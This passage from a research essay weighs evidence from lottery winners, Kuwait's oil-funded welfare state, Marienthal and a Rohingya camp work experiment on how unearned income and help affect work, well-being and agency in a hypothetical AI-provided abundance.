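| Massachusetts (winner only) | Median 635,000 dollars over 20 years | 0.6 | 15 cents |
| Sweden (household) | Mostly under 1,400 dollars, but almost 1,500 above 140,000 | 1.3 | 29 cents |
| United States (household) | Median 44,000 dollars after tax | 2.3 | 52 cents |

Some of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth, and that the results are similar when the measures are comparable. Taxes also affect the Swedish estimate. When Cesarini and colleagues counted only the winner's after-tax earnings and assumed 2 per cent interest, they got 13 cents for Sweden and 14 for Massachusetts.

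Larger prizes reduce earnings by less per dollar won. Americans who won between $30,000 and $300,000 cut their annual earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 of wealth, while those who won over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. Once a winner has stopped working, a bigger prize cannot reduce earnings any further.

Even after these explanations, European estimates remain clearly smaller than American ones on comparable measures, and Golosov and colleagues warn against using one country's figure in a model of another. Sweden and the United States are both rich countries where people can earn wages. If results differ this much between them, a forecast for a society without wages is much less reliable.

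Among American lottery winners in the lowest quarter of incomes, each extra dollar of yearly income for life reduced earnings by 31 cents, close to the 29 cents in the OpenResearch trial. This is some evidence that people on low incomes would not reduce their earnings far more if payments lasted for life instead of the trial's three years, although lottery players may differ from people who join a trial.

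### How many large winners stop working

In the Massachusetts study, 43 winners received more than 100,000 dollars a year, which allows a rough test of whether people stop working in large numbers once they have enough to live on. The table shows the share of each group with any earnings. The figures for other winners of yearly prizes are calculated from the averages that Imbens and colleagues published.

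| | Year before winning | First year after | Sixth year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 biggest winners | 70% | 49% | 33% |
| Other winners of yearly prizes | 75% | 72% | 60% |
| Winners of one small prize | 69% | 68% | 57% |

Employment fell by 12 points among people with one small prize, mostly as they grew older. If it would have fallen by the same amount among the biggest winners without their large prizes, 58 per cent of them would still have had earnings in the sixth year. In fact 33 per cent did, so about four in ten of those who would have been working had stopped.

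The biggest winners received an average of 160,000 dollars a year and had previously earned about 17,000, so the prize raised their personal income roughly tenfold before tax. Their employment fell by about 43 per cent. Extending the results of the cash trials at a constant elasticity gave a 34 per cent fall for a tenfold rise in household income, but the group had only 43 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their average earnings fell further than their employment, to 6,800 dollars, because some who kept working earned less.

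Among winners of smaller yearly prizes, the share with earnings fell by only about 3 percentage points more than in the comparison group. Yet half of all the yearly prizes were worth at least 32,000 dollars, more than the average worker in the sample earned. This is evidence against a sharp drop in employment once people can afford to live without a job, at least when they can still earn money by working.

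The result for the biggest winners is less reliable, because the size of the prize appeared random only among the smaller winners, and the biggest winners were more often men. A person who earned a few hundred dollars in a year also counts as working. These problems are unlikely to fully explain the fall in the share working from 70 to 33 per cent, which is evidence against the claim that people keep working however much they receive.

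The newer studies measure the effect of smaller sums more precisely. In the American tax records, winning 100,000 dollars lowered the chance of having a job by 3.7 percentage points. The effect was 5.2 points for winners in the lowest quarter of incomes and 2.3 for those in the highest. Better-paid winners more often kept working but earned less. In Sweden, a prize of about 140,000 dollars cut the average working week by 1.3 hours and employment by 2 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu used this employment figure in their calculation for Alaska.

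Some Swedish winners received monthly payments of 10,000 to 50,000 kronor for between 10 and 50 years, which is close to a generous lifelong income. They reduced their earnings by about as much as people who won lump sums of similar value. Unlike many Kenyan villagers, winners did not use the money to start businesses. Winners' income from self-employment fell in both countries, which suggests that a lack of capital had not kept most of them from starting businesses.

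### Satisfaction, happiness and mental health

Earnings records don't show whether people who stop working are enjoying themselves or have lost their sense of purpose. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, so they could not pick out favourable results afterwards.

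| | Effect of 100,000 dollars, in standard deviations | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | +0.067 | +0.043 to +0.091 |
| Satisfaction with life | +0.037 | +0.010 to +0.064 |
| Happiness | +0.016 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Mental health | +0.013 | −0.018 to +0.044 |

The gain in life satisfaction is about 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. It showed no sign of fading, even among people who had won more than a decade earlier, so winners had not grown used to the money. Most of the gain seems to come from winners feeling better about their finances.

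The popular claim that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else goes back to a 1978 study by Brickman and two co-authors. It compared 22 winners in Illinois with 22 other people, a sample too small to distinguish a modest gain from none. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted its result to the scale used in their Swedish study, the effect on happiness was 0.014, almost the same as their own estimate. The 1978 study did not look separately at life satisfaction, where the Swedish gain is clearest.

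The mental health score is the measure most relevant to agency. According to SOFI, the Stockholm institute where Lindqvist works, it covers anxiety, sleep, and whether people feel important and able to solve everyday problems. If lasting wealth made people feel useless or helpless, the score should have dropped. The margin of error rules out an average fall of more than about 0.02 standard deviations per 100,000 dollars, though better sleep could hide a small loss in feeling useful in the overall score. About half of the respondents left a question about work blank, probably because they had retired, so the average may be weak evidence about people who give up a job in mid-career.

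Winners were also slightly more satisfied with their spare time, though the difference could be due to chance, and the survey did not record how they spent that time. In earlier work on Swedish winners, the same researchers found little effect on health or on children's outcomes, apart from a small drop in the use of prescribed mental health drugs. This is mildly reassuring about growing up in a family with unearned wealth, but these children, like the Eastern Cherokee children, could still expect to need a job.

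### From a few winners to everyone

A lottery winner becomes richer and also moves ahead of the neighbours. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two effects. Suppose that satisfaction changes as follows:

change in satisfaction = a × gain in own wealth + b × gain relative to neighbours.

When one person on a street wins the lottery, their wealth rises by the same amount in absolute terms and relative to their neighbours, so lottery studies measure the combined effect of both gains. If AI made everybody richer by the same amount, nobody would move ahead of anyone else, and only the effect of absolute wealth would remain. If half of the measured 0.037 gain in satisfaction came from relative wealth, the gain for everyone would be about 0.018. Lottery results therefore probably overstate how much abundance would improve satisfaction.

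The effect of rank on effort is harder to predict. Some people work to keep up with others, and a winner who has overtaken those people can relax. If everyone became equally rich, people would still want to compete, and some might do so through sport or music once wages were gone. Others might stop competing because money no longer showed who was ahead. The lottery studies don't show which response would be more common.

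Lottery winners are rare, so most of their friends still go to work. If McFarland is right that people would follow their friends out of work, lottery results understate how many would leave during a transition in which jobs still existed. Having more friends with free time might help people start a choir or a football team, or it might make doing very little seem normal.

Winners can also keep their jobs. Some of the biggest winners in Massachusetts kept working though they hardly needed the money, which suggests that they valued something else about work, such as colleagues or a sense of being useful. People would have to find these things elsewhere if no employer needed them. For this reason, the lottery results probably make life with abundance look better than it would be. They may also overstate the security it would bring, because winners own their wealth, while people supported by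 AI might depend on a provider that could withdraw its support.

Lottery winners can hire a cleaner, an accountant or a tutor for their children, which is the closest lottery wealth comes to AI that does tasks for people. Imbens and colleagues recorded what winners spent on cars and houses, but none of these studies measured how much help winners hired or whether they lost skills as a result. Hired help costs money and takes time to arrange, so even rich people have reasons to do many things themselves. AI help would remove most of those reasons. Winners therefore probably do more for themselves than people with unlimited help would, but the studies don't show how much more, or whether doing less would harm anyone.

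## The Gulf states: citizens supported by oil income

Oil income has supported all of Kuwait's citizens for several generations, whereas lottery winners live among people who still need a wage. The support is also far larger than Alaska's dividend or Iran's transfer. Foreigners do nearly all the work in Kuwait outside government. Someone who believes abundance makes people passive can therefore cite the Gulf, where many citizens hold secure government jobs with short hours and leave the harder work to migrants.

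### How the money reaches Kuwaitis

Oil turned Kuwait from a modest trading emirate into a rich city-state within decades. El-Katiri, Fattouh and Segal argue in *Anatomy of an oil-based welfare state* (2011) that the most important fact about this wealth is that it has benefited the citizens. But little of it reaches them as unconditional cash. The constitution gives every Kuwaiti a right to work, and the state meets this obligation mainly by hiring citizens itself.

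The table draws on *Towards a National Jobs Strategy for Kuwait* (Afif, Al-Janahi and colleagues, 2023), a World Bank study, and the *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), a regular review of the economy by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| Support | What it provides | What the citizen must do |
|---|---|---|
| Government job | 40 to 60 per cent more pay than a comparable private job, and shorter hours | Hold the post |
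| Wage top-up | A state payment on top of a private salary | Hold a private job |
| Student allowance | 200 dinars a month (about 650 dollars), or 500 if married | Enrol in higher education |
| Housing | A plot or a house, with an interest-free loan | Join a queue of more than 105,000 families |
| Cheap energy | Subsidies costing about 7 per cent of national output | Use fuel and electricity |

Citizens get free health care and schooling. They have also received occasional grants, such as the 1,000 dinars the emir gave each of them in 2011, but a single payment of that size doesn't let anyone give up work.

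The government's wage bill exceeds 31 per cent of national output, so government jobs are by far the most expensive item. Energy subsidies average about 2,200 dollars a year per resident, but households that use more electricity get more. *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait* (Hertog, 2020) concludes that the present system favours richer households and distorts the labour market.

### Who works

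At the end of June 2026, 80.1 per cent of working Kuwaitis had public-sector jobs, and foreigners made up 96.4 per cent of the private workforce, according to GPA's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). Kuwait also had 883,308 domestic workers, all foreign. Drawing on the same official register as GPA, the Indian newspaper Madhyamam reported that 32 per cent of citizens were in the labour force.

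That figure sounds like mass idleness, but it appears to include children. Al-Anba's *901 8 ألف مواطن ومقيم خارج قوة العمل* (2026) put the number of citizens outside the labour force at about 523,000, which seems to cover only people old enough to work. The register counted about 496,000 Kuwaitis in the workforce, so the share of older teenagers and adults who take part is roughly

496,000 / (496,000 + 523,000) ≈ 49 per cent.

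This is still low. The World Bank's *Kuwait*, an economic outlook from April 2026, reports that 71 per cent of people aged 15 and over in the whole country, including migrants, are employed. But most migrants came to Kuwait to work, so they are a poor standard for a population that includes students, parents and grandparents.

About 186,000 of the Kuwaiti citizens outside the labour force are retired and have an income. There are fewer than three citizens in the workforce for each retired one, even though roughly a third of citizens are children, which suggests that many Kuwaitis retire early. A pension is closer to unconditional income than a government salary is, because the recipient no longer has to go to work. Early retirement is therefore some evidence that people stop working when they can afford to, as many of the biggest lottery winners in Massachusetts did.

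Women make up 58 per cent of employed Kuwaitis in the official counts for early 2025 published by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. The register used above has about equal numbers of men and women. It may include soldiers whom the official counts leave out, since its total is higher and nearly all the extra workers are men.

The World Bank puts unemployment at 15.1 per cent among young people and nearly 30 per cent among young women, compared with 2.2 per cent overall. Unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work, so these rates show a shortage of acceptable jobs more than a lack of interest in working.

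### Paying people to attend

A government job combines a share of the oil wealth with a condition that cash trials leave out. Suppose, with invented hours, that a private job takes eight hours a day and a similar government job takes six but pays 50 per cent more. Pay per hour in the government job is then

1.5 × 8 / 6 = 2 times

as high. An ambitious person and a lazy one would both have good reason to take it. Their choice tells us little about what either would do if the same share of oil wealth arrived without the job.

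The IMF adds that pay and promotion depend more on length of service than on performance. Citizens therefore earn little from extra effort at work, for reasons unrelated to their wealth. In January 2026 Kuwait's Civil Service Council approved changes that tie allowances to performance, which may eventually show how much of the problem came from the pay rules.

Afif and colleagues surveyed 4,500 public employees between November 2020 and March 2021. Among those under 35, 44 per cent felt that their department had no clear goals, and 30 per cent had no clear goals of their own. Employees without clear goals were less satisfied with their jobs. Only 48 per cent of the younger group were satisfied, compared with nearly 60 per cent of older colleagues. These employees may well feel that their days lack purpose, but the state pays them to attend an overstaffed office, whereas someone with a guaranteed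 income could leave.

Guaranteed jobs also affect what people study. Afif and colleagues quote an earlier World Bank report that found more than 2,000 vacancies for graduate nurses and no Kuwaiti applicants, although Kuwaiti nurses earn almost twice as much as foreign ones. Teachers are paid about the same as nurses and have shorter hours and long holidays. Engineers, meanwhile, were waiting 18 to 24 months for a government post. Fewer than a fifth of students had considered private employers' demand for graduates when they chose a subject. Most chose by personal interest and ability. One might hope people would choose this way if they didn't need to earn a living, but in Kuwait it leaves many of them waiting for the same jobs.

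The clearest sign of dependence is in how people look for work. Among 911 jobseekers recruited through social media, 87 per cent agreed that the government is responsible for finding every Kuwaiti a job, and 68 per cent agreed that they should look for one themselves. Thirty per cent agreed with the first statement but not the second, and this group was much less likely to search online. Among final-year students who said they were looking for work, 43 per cent had spent no time looking in the past week.

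More Kuwaitis look for private-sector work when government jobs become harder to get. In 2024, as the state hired fewer people, citizens filled more new jobs in the private sector than in the public sector for the first time in a decade, according to the IMF. *Shift in workforce trends as more Kuwaitis turn to private sector employment*, in The Times Kuwait, reports that their applications for private jobs rose by 60 per cent in 2025, though two thirds of registered jobseekers still preferred the government. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) describes young citizens across the Gulf who can no longer get government jobs and must compete with low-paid migrants. If decades of support had removed people's ability to act for themselves, we would not expect them to adjust this quickly. However, those who applied may have been the more energetic ones.

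### What people would do without needing a wage

The survey asked public employees what they would do if they did not need their wage, a question that comes close to separating the income from the job.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Start my own business | 39% |
| Stay in my current job | 38% |
| Look for a different public job | 6% |
| Volunteer | 6% |
| Look for a private-sector job | 5% |
| Stop working | 5% |

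The small number of people who chose the last answer is evidence against passivity. However, people predict their own behaviour poorly, and a plan to stop work is embarrassing to admit. The OpenResearch recipients were interested in business but started few firms, and far more than 5 per cent of the biggest Massachusetts winners stopped working, so the true figure for Kuwait is probably well above 5 per cent. The sample was also unrepresentative, since employees chose whether to answer an online survey during the pandemic.

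Nineteen per cent of the employees already owned a business or helped with a family one, so some of the interest in business is real. Many owners keep their government post because they like its security or can manage both. Afif and colleagues doubt that a basic income would move many people into private employment, but they think it could reduce the fear of risk that stops people from leaving to run a business full-time. The twelve-year promise in Kenya appears to have had a similar effect. A government salary has the opposite effect because it ends when the employee resigns.

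Students are more relevant to the AI question, since they and often their parents grew up with the state's support. Only about 1 per cent of those surveyed did not plan to work. This bears on McFarland's point about upbringing, because Kuwaiti students still expect to have a job, even though many want one with the government. But their society still rewards having a job, so the survey doesn't show whether they would keep that expectation if nobody needed human workers.

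### Effort, schooling and health

Private employers give mixed accounts of how hard Kuwaitis work. Afif and colleagues interviewed managers at eight large firms, and about half said their experience had confirmed the stereotype that Kuwaitis leave early and lack commitment. Others disagreed, and one in health care described Kuwaiti staff so dedicated that they took work home. In most of the industries, Kuwaitis stayed with a firm as long as foreigners did, or longer. Eight interviews are too few to show which account is typical, and the comparison with migrants is unfair. The managers attributed migrants' drive to necessity. A migrant who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country, so when migrants work harder than citizens, the law is part of the reason.

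The IMF finds that Kuwait's education results are behind those of other Gulf states and of countries with similar incomes. Oil support alone can't explain this, because the other Gulf states also share oil wealth with their citizens.

Life expectancy in Kuwait is high, at 83.2 years, but the figure covers all residents. Most migrants arrive healthy and go home before old age, so it is a poor guide to how long citizens live. Obesity and diabetes are unusually common in Kuwait, but this may not be due to comfort and servants, because obesity is about as common in Egypt, which is much poorer. National averages for life satisfaction also mix citizens with migrants, whose lives are very different. The evidence on well-being is therefore much weaker than that from the Swedish lottery.

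### Saudi women after 2016

Saudi Arabia is a better test of whether oil income or rules kept people out of work. It too has long shared its oil wealth through public jobs and cheap energy, but law and custom also kept most women at home. The government announced a broad reform programme in 2016 and allowed women to drive in 2018. In 2019 it let them travel abroad without a male guardian's permission and banned employers from discriminating by sex. The share of Saudi women in the labour force rose from about a fifth in 2016 to about a third by the end of 2020.

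That is a rise of more than ten percentage points in four years, a much larger change than the OpenResearch payments caused. Many Saudi women took jobs once the reforms allowed them to travel to work, so their earlier absence from the workforce was not proof that oil wealth had made them passive.

The effect of the reforms is hard to isolate because over the same years the government also raised energy prices, introduced a sales tax and pressed firms to hire Saudis. Some women may have gone to work because their families had less money, which would be an income effect in reverse. In Kuwait, women already held at least half of citizens' jobs while the state's support remained generous, so generous support and high employment among women can evidently exist together.

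Some Saudi women also still want jobs but cannot find them. Jadwa's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026) puts their unemployment rate at 10.3 per cent at the end of 2025, down from 11.9 per cent a year earlier. The rate for men rose from 4.3 to 5.6 per cent. The number of Saudis in private-sector jobs grew by 5.8 per cent, to 2.55 million, so the fall in women's unemployment may not simply reflect women giving up looking for work.

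### Migrants and machines

Kuwait resembles a society supported by AI in three ways that no trial does: support covers all citizens, children grow up with it, and someone else does most of the work. Kuwait also shows the risk of depending on a single source of income. In spring 2026, war in the region stopped all of its oil exports, and the World Bank forecast that the economy would shrink by 6.4 per cent that year. The share of working citizens in public jobs still barely changed between late 2025 and June 2026. The government could draw on investments worth more than six years of national output, whereas a person who relied on an AI company for everything might have no such reserve.

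But oil wealth isn't randomly assigned. Kuwait differs from countries without it in religion, climate, family life and much else, so we can't attribute differences in outcomes to abundance alone. The support also comes mostly as a job, so the Gulf offers little evidence about unconditional cash. Its record is a stronger argument against guaranteeing people pointless work once AI does the useful jobs than against giving them money.

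Migrant workers are also only a partial stand-in for AI. Kuwait has more than one domestic worker for every two citizens, although some work for foreign families. A cook and a driver save a family hours each day, which may be one reason so many Kuwaiti women have jobs. But they don't write a daughter's essays, choose her degree or run her business. She still needs to learn to do these things, because employers want qualifications and even the state's wage top-up depends partly on the worker's degree. An AI that could do all of this would take over tasks that Kuwaitis still do for themselves.

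## Marienthal and the Rohingya camps: income without available work

Unlike Kuwaiti citizens, who are guaranteed jobs, people in Marienthal and the Rohingya camps had some income but almost no chance of earning a wage. Most cash studies lack this condition. Marienthal was an Austrian village built around a textile factory. Nearly all its jobs disappeared within a year, and most families then lived on unemployment relief. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh get food aid but have no legal right to work. People in both places were also very poor, so neither case resembles abundance.

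### A village without its factory

The Marienthal factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. About two years later a team of psychologists arrived to study the village. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the findings in German in 1933 as *Marienthal*. The team compiled files on all 478 families, 367 of which had nobody in work. To win people's trust, the researchers handed out clothes, ran a free clinic and taught a course in pattern design.

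The villagers had far more time to read than before, but library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging and acquired more books. Jahoda and her co-authors say this was mainly because fewer people borrowed. But in their own figures, the number of books per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60, which would account for the whole drop.

Club life and newspaper reading declined too.

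| | Change |
|---|---|
| Social Democratic Party, members, 1927–31 | −33% |
| Athletic club, members, 1927–31 | −52% |
| Serious socialist newspaper, subscriptions, 1927–30 | −60% |
| Lighter socialist newspaper, subscriptions | −27% |
| Cycling club, members | No change |
| Cremation society, members | +19% |

Cost doesn't explain the pattern. The clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing for unemployed members, and the serious newspaper cost the unemployed less than half as much as the lighter one. The cycling club and the cremation society, which kept their members, both offered a financial benefit, such as bicycle insurance.

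The researchers asked people to write down what they did in each hour of a day. One man's entry for the hour after ten in the morning was "In the meantime midday comes around". About four fifths of the men spent their mornings sitting around, playing cards at the workers' club or doing a few small chores. The researchers also timed people walking on the main street from a hidden window. Ten of the 17 women walked at three miles an hour, but only seven of the 33 men did.

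The women of Marienthal still had to cook, mend clothes and manage a tight budget, and three quarters of them spent the morning on housework. Jahoda and colleagues call them unpaid rather than unemployed, and found no sign that they had lost their sense of time as the men had. Many still wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the wage, even though housework had kept them up half the night when they worked there. An AI that ran the household would also take over the chores that structured these women's days, so in that respect people in the target setting would be closer to the men of Marienthal than to the women.

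Some villagers stayed active. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager complained that the actors had lost their enthusiasm. Most families kept an allotment, and many grew flowers where they could have grown potatoes. About fifty women joined the pattern design course, which was so popular that the team extended it. The researchers judged 23 per cent of families to be "unbroken", meaning that they still made plans and looked for work, 70 per cent to be resigned and 7 per cent to be broken. Sixty people, most of them under 40, had already emigrated, so the village had probably lost some of its most energetic residents before the study began.

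### Poverty or lack of work

The Marienthal families were living on about a quarter of their former wages, and that support was temporary, so their experience may not show what life without jobs would be like for people with a secure income. Regular relief lasted 20 to 30 weeks. A lower emergency payment followed for another 22 to 52 weeks, and then the state paid nothing. On the day before a relief payment, half of the 38 schoolchildren whose lunches a teacher recorded had dry bread or no lunch.

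Hunger and worry could have caused much of the apathy even without idleness. Unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month per adult equivalent, while broken ones had between 19 and 25. Some of the broken families may have been poorer because a parent drank or had given up, so low income was not necessarily the cause. Still, the families that received the least were the most passive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if support itself had made them passive.

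Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, connects the political origins of the Marienthal study with Austrian Marxism and says readers have largely overlooked them. Many Marxists of the time expected mass unemployment to bring revolt. The researchers instead reported resignation, which was probably not what their political allies hoped they would find.

Marie Jahoda later developed an explanation that does not depend on poverty. In a 1982 book quoted in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025), she argued that people have lasting needs that a job happens to meet. A job makes them keep regular hours and brings them into contact with people outside the family. It involves them in a shared effort where they can feel useful, gives them a recognised place in society, and keeps them active. Psychologists call these the latent benefits of work, as distinct from pay.

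If Jahoda was right, money alone would not have restored the old life of Marienthal. But nothing on her list requires an employer. A choir also meets at fixed times, and its members depend on one another. The village had a choir, a theatre and a library, and people drifted away from most of what it offered, which suggests that free time does not turn into organised activity by itself. The 1930s study cannot show whether they would have drifted away if they had had enough to eat.

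### The job guarantee in the same town

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to everyone there who had been out of work for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of training, participants either took a subsidised job with a private employer or joined a new social enterprise. They restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Many of these projects were the participants' own ideas. People could refuse the job and keep their benefits, but nobody refused.

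Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the scheme, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021 the early group had jobs and the late group was still in training. The early group scored 0.108 higher on a questionnaire based on Jahoda's list, scored from 0 to 1.

| Part of the questionnaire | Early group's advantage |
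|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | +0.20 |
| Social recognition | +0.14 |
| Activity | +0.11 |
| Social contact | +0.09 |
| Shared purpose | +0.06 |
| Structured time | +0.05 |

The largest improvement is in money worries, as expected, since the jobs raised participants' income from 888 to 1,280 euros a month. Without that item, the average gain falls from 0.108 to about 0.09. Most of the benefit is in the things Jahoda named, but the extra 392 euros a month may have contributed to those too. Someone with money to spare can meet friends in a café, and neighbours may respect a person who no longer looks poor. Only about 40 people answered the questionnaire, and of the five non-financial gains, only the one in recognition is clearly larger than chance would produce.

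A year later, when both groups had jobs, they still scored higher than long-term unemployed people in similar towns. This suggests that the gains were not just due to the novelty of having a job, although only 30 per cent of the people approached in those towns answered the survey. In the earlier comparison, anxiety and depression improved too little to rule out chance.

The scheme shows that long-term unemployed people will take suitable work when someone offers it, and are better off for it. But researchers would have had to give another group the same 392 euros without a job to separate the effect of the work from the effect of the income.

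### Equal pay, with and without a job

An experiment in the Rohingya camps included a group with income but no available work. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh to escape ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the past two weeks. At the start, 78 per cent had symptoms that qualified as depression. The researchers assigned treatments to parts of the camps by lottery.

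| Group | People, roughly | Weekly pay | Change in psychosocial index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | 50 taka (0.60 dollars) for answering a survey | None, by definition |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka (5.30 dollars) for answering a survey | +0.06, not statistically significant |
| Work | 415 | 450 taka on average, for about three days' work | +0.21 |

The job lasted eight weeks and took about two and a half hours a day. Four times a day, workers walked around their part of the camp and ticked pictures on a sheet to record what fifteen neighbours were doing. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to provide better services.

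The index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, a sense of stability and a sense of control over one's life. The cash was a large sum in the camps, probably enough to double what a person could consume, yet it had only a small effect. The gap of 0.15 between the two paid groups is the best available estimate of how much a job improves wellbeing apart from the pay, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

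Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where it is hard to inflate a score to please an interviewer. Six weeks after the job ended, they still reported less stress and a greater sense of control than the comparison group. In Kenya, people with twelve years of guaranteed payments felt slightly less in control than their neighbours. These results suggest that having something to do may support agency in a way money alone does not.

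### How many would work for nothing

At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. They then gave anyone willing to work for free a choice between doing so and answering a short survey for 200 taka, a bit less than half the usual weekly pay.

Different parts of the study give different figures for the result. In their introduction, Hussam and colleagues report that 69 per cent of workers would work unpaid, and that 77 per cent of that group would also turn down the 200 taka. The share of all workers who would give up the money is therefore

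0.69 × 0.77 ≈ 0.53.

In the detailed results, 97 per cent wanted the extra week, 73 per cent of those would do it unpaid, and 78 per cent of those would turn down the money:

0.97 × 0.73 × 0.78 ≈ 0.55.

The abstract of Hussam and colleagues' published article, however, reports that 66 per cent would forgo cash to work for free, which matches neither calculation. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a summary of the research, repeats the 66 per cent alongside figures of 70 and 55 without reconciling them. The safest reading is that about seven in ten would work a week for nothing, and slightly more than half would give up 200 taka to do so.

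These were real choices, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it. Some may have hoped the work would lead to another job. The researchers tested this by giving half the participants a certificate to show future employers, and the certificate made no difference to well-being. Former workers were also no more likely than cash recipients to expect a job later. But people who would happily work unpaid for a week might not do so for a year.

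### Being valuable to one's family

Hussam and her co-authors tested which part of the job made workers feel better. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, so the benefit seems to come from doing the work and not just from having the status of an employee. People who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than others, which counts against relief from boredom as the explanation. Workers who received a calendar of their shifts did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, but this is a weak test of Jahoda's point about structured time because both groups had shifts.

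The researchers favour the explanation that a job made people feel valuable to their families. They asked participants to rate their own value to the family on a scale where the most valuable member was a 10. Workers rated themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than cash recipients did. The difference came almost entirely from men, who rated themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they received cash. Women rated themselves higher in both cases. Men in this conservative community expect to be the breadwinners, and receiving money they had hardly worked for may have reminded them that they weren't filling that role.

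The choice about unpaid work doesn't fit this explanation well. A man who wanted to provide for his family would be expected to take the 200 taka, which was about as much as the average participant had in savings, but more than half of the workers preferred the unpaid job. Perhaps going out to work made them feel respectable even if they brought nothing home, or perhaps the work had some other value that the researchers did not measure. The researchers acknowledge that they can't settle the cause, since they varied few features of the job separately.

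"The Psychosocial Value of Employment" also warns against applying its results elsewhere. The job was part-time and clerical, it had a stated purpose, and the employer was kind. The refugees had lost their homes and could not leave the camps freely. People with abundance provided by AI could travel, study or build a boat, and would have less need for an employer to give them something to do. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much they would miss having a job.

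### If everyone knew that AI could do it better

If useful jobs disappeared, a government could invent jobs to replace them. The camp experiment is somewhat encouraging, because researchers had invented the job that participants did. Hussam and her co-authors note that participants could have organised something similar themselves but had not, and conclude that working for an employer adds value to a task. They also cite a study in which 94 per cent of people in jobs that sociologists had called useless or alienating regarded their own work as meaningful.

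Jahoda might have agreed. When she went back to Marienthal in 1933, Austria's authoritarian government was putting unemployed people into a labour service. According to the introduction to a later edition of *Marienthal*, she opposed the regime but supported the scheme, and wrote, "Only the provision of any work could counter the resignation".

But the refugees believed that aid organisations needed their tally sheets, and nobody had told them that a camera on a pole could count more accurately. None of these studies tested what happens when workers know that a machine would do the job better. The effect may depend on why they value the work. Someone who enjoys the walk and finishing a task would lose little, just as runners still train although cars are faster, but someone who works in order to be needed would lose a great deal. A family that values a man for his wage may stop doing so once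 they know that the government pays him to keep him occupied. The young Kuwaiti officials who had no clear goals at work were less satisfied with their jobs, which suggests that a salary and a desk are not enough to make a job satisfying.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the camp experiment and telling half of the workers that software already collects the same information. Until someone does, the 0.15 gap between work and cash is evidence only about work that people think is useful.

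### Adding work without taking away help

These results do not show that an AI should withhold help so that people have something to do, because the experiment did not test withholding help. The refugees who worked kept their food rations and received as much money as the cash group. They were better off because someone had offered them a further opportunity, and nobody had to lose any help for it. In Gramatneusiedl, too, people who declined a job could stay on benefits. In a policy briefing on the scheme, INET Oxford argues that job guarantees can work well alongside a basic income because the two serve different purposes.

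In 1930s Marienthal, officials stopped relief payments to a woman who had delivered milk in exchange for some to give her children, and to a man who had earned a little money playing the mouth organ.

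## Care homes and AI chatbots: help that does the task

Unlike cash, help from another person or an AI can replace the recipient's own effort, so it is closer to what pessimists fear from abundance. Psychologists tested this kind of help in care homes decades before chatbots could provide it.

### Help with a puzzle

In 1982 the doctor Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer published a trial with 72 residents of an American nursing home. They gave the residents a simple puzzle and assigned them at random to three groups. Researchers helped one group put the pieces together, only encouraged another, and left the third alone. When the residents later worked without help, the group that researchers had helped did worse than the group they had only encouraged.

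The residents who got help had less practice, which may be the whole explanation. They may also have taken the help as a sign that the staff thought they were incapable. Lost practice would matter just as much with AI, but the second explanation might not apply, since few people who get an answer from a chatbot conclude that anyone thinks less of them.

The trial provides little evidence about lasting disability, because each group had about 24 frail people and none of them needed to do the task. But it does show that well-meant help can leave people doing worse on their own soon afterwards.

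Langer and Rodin's earlier study at a Connecticut nursing home, *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), tested the effect of giving residents more choice and responsibility, which is broader than giving them practice. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices, and gave them a plant to look after. The administrator told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active than the others, and their sense of well-being improved.

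The researchers randomly assigned the messages to whole floors, not individual residents, so a livelier nurse on one floor could have produced the same result. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, only 45 residents answered the question about happiness, and 51 per cent did not. Average happiness rose by 0.34 points on the floor given more responsibility and fell by 0.15 on the other.

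The study became famous for its follow-up 18 months later, when 7 of 47 residents from the first floor had died, compared with 13 of 44 from the other. In the original calculation, the difference looked very unlikely to be due to chance. Green (2014), a psychologist, found that the published correction cut the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74. If the treatment had no effect, a gap this large would appear about 8 per cent of the time. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, the correction called for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths.

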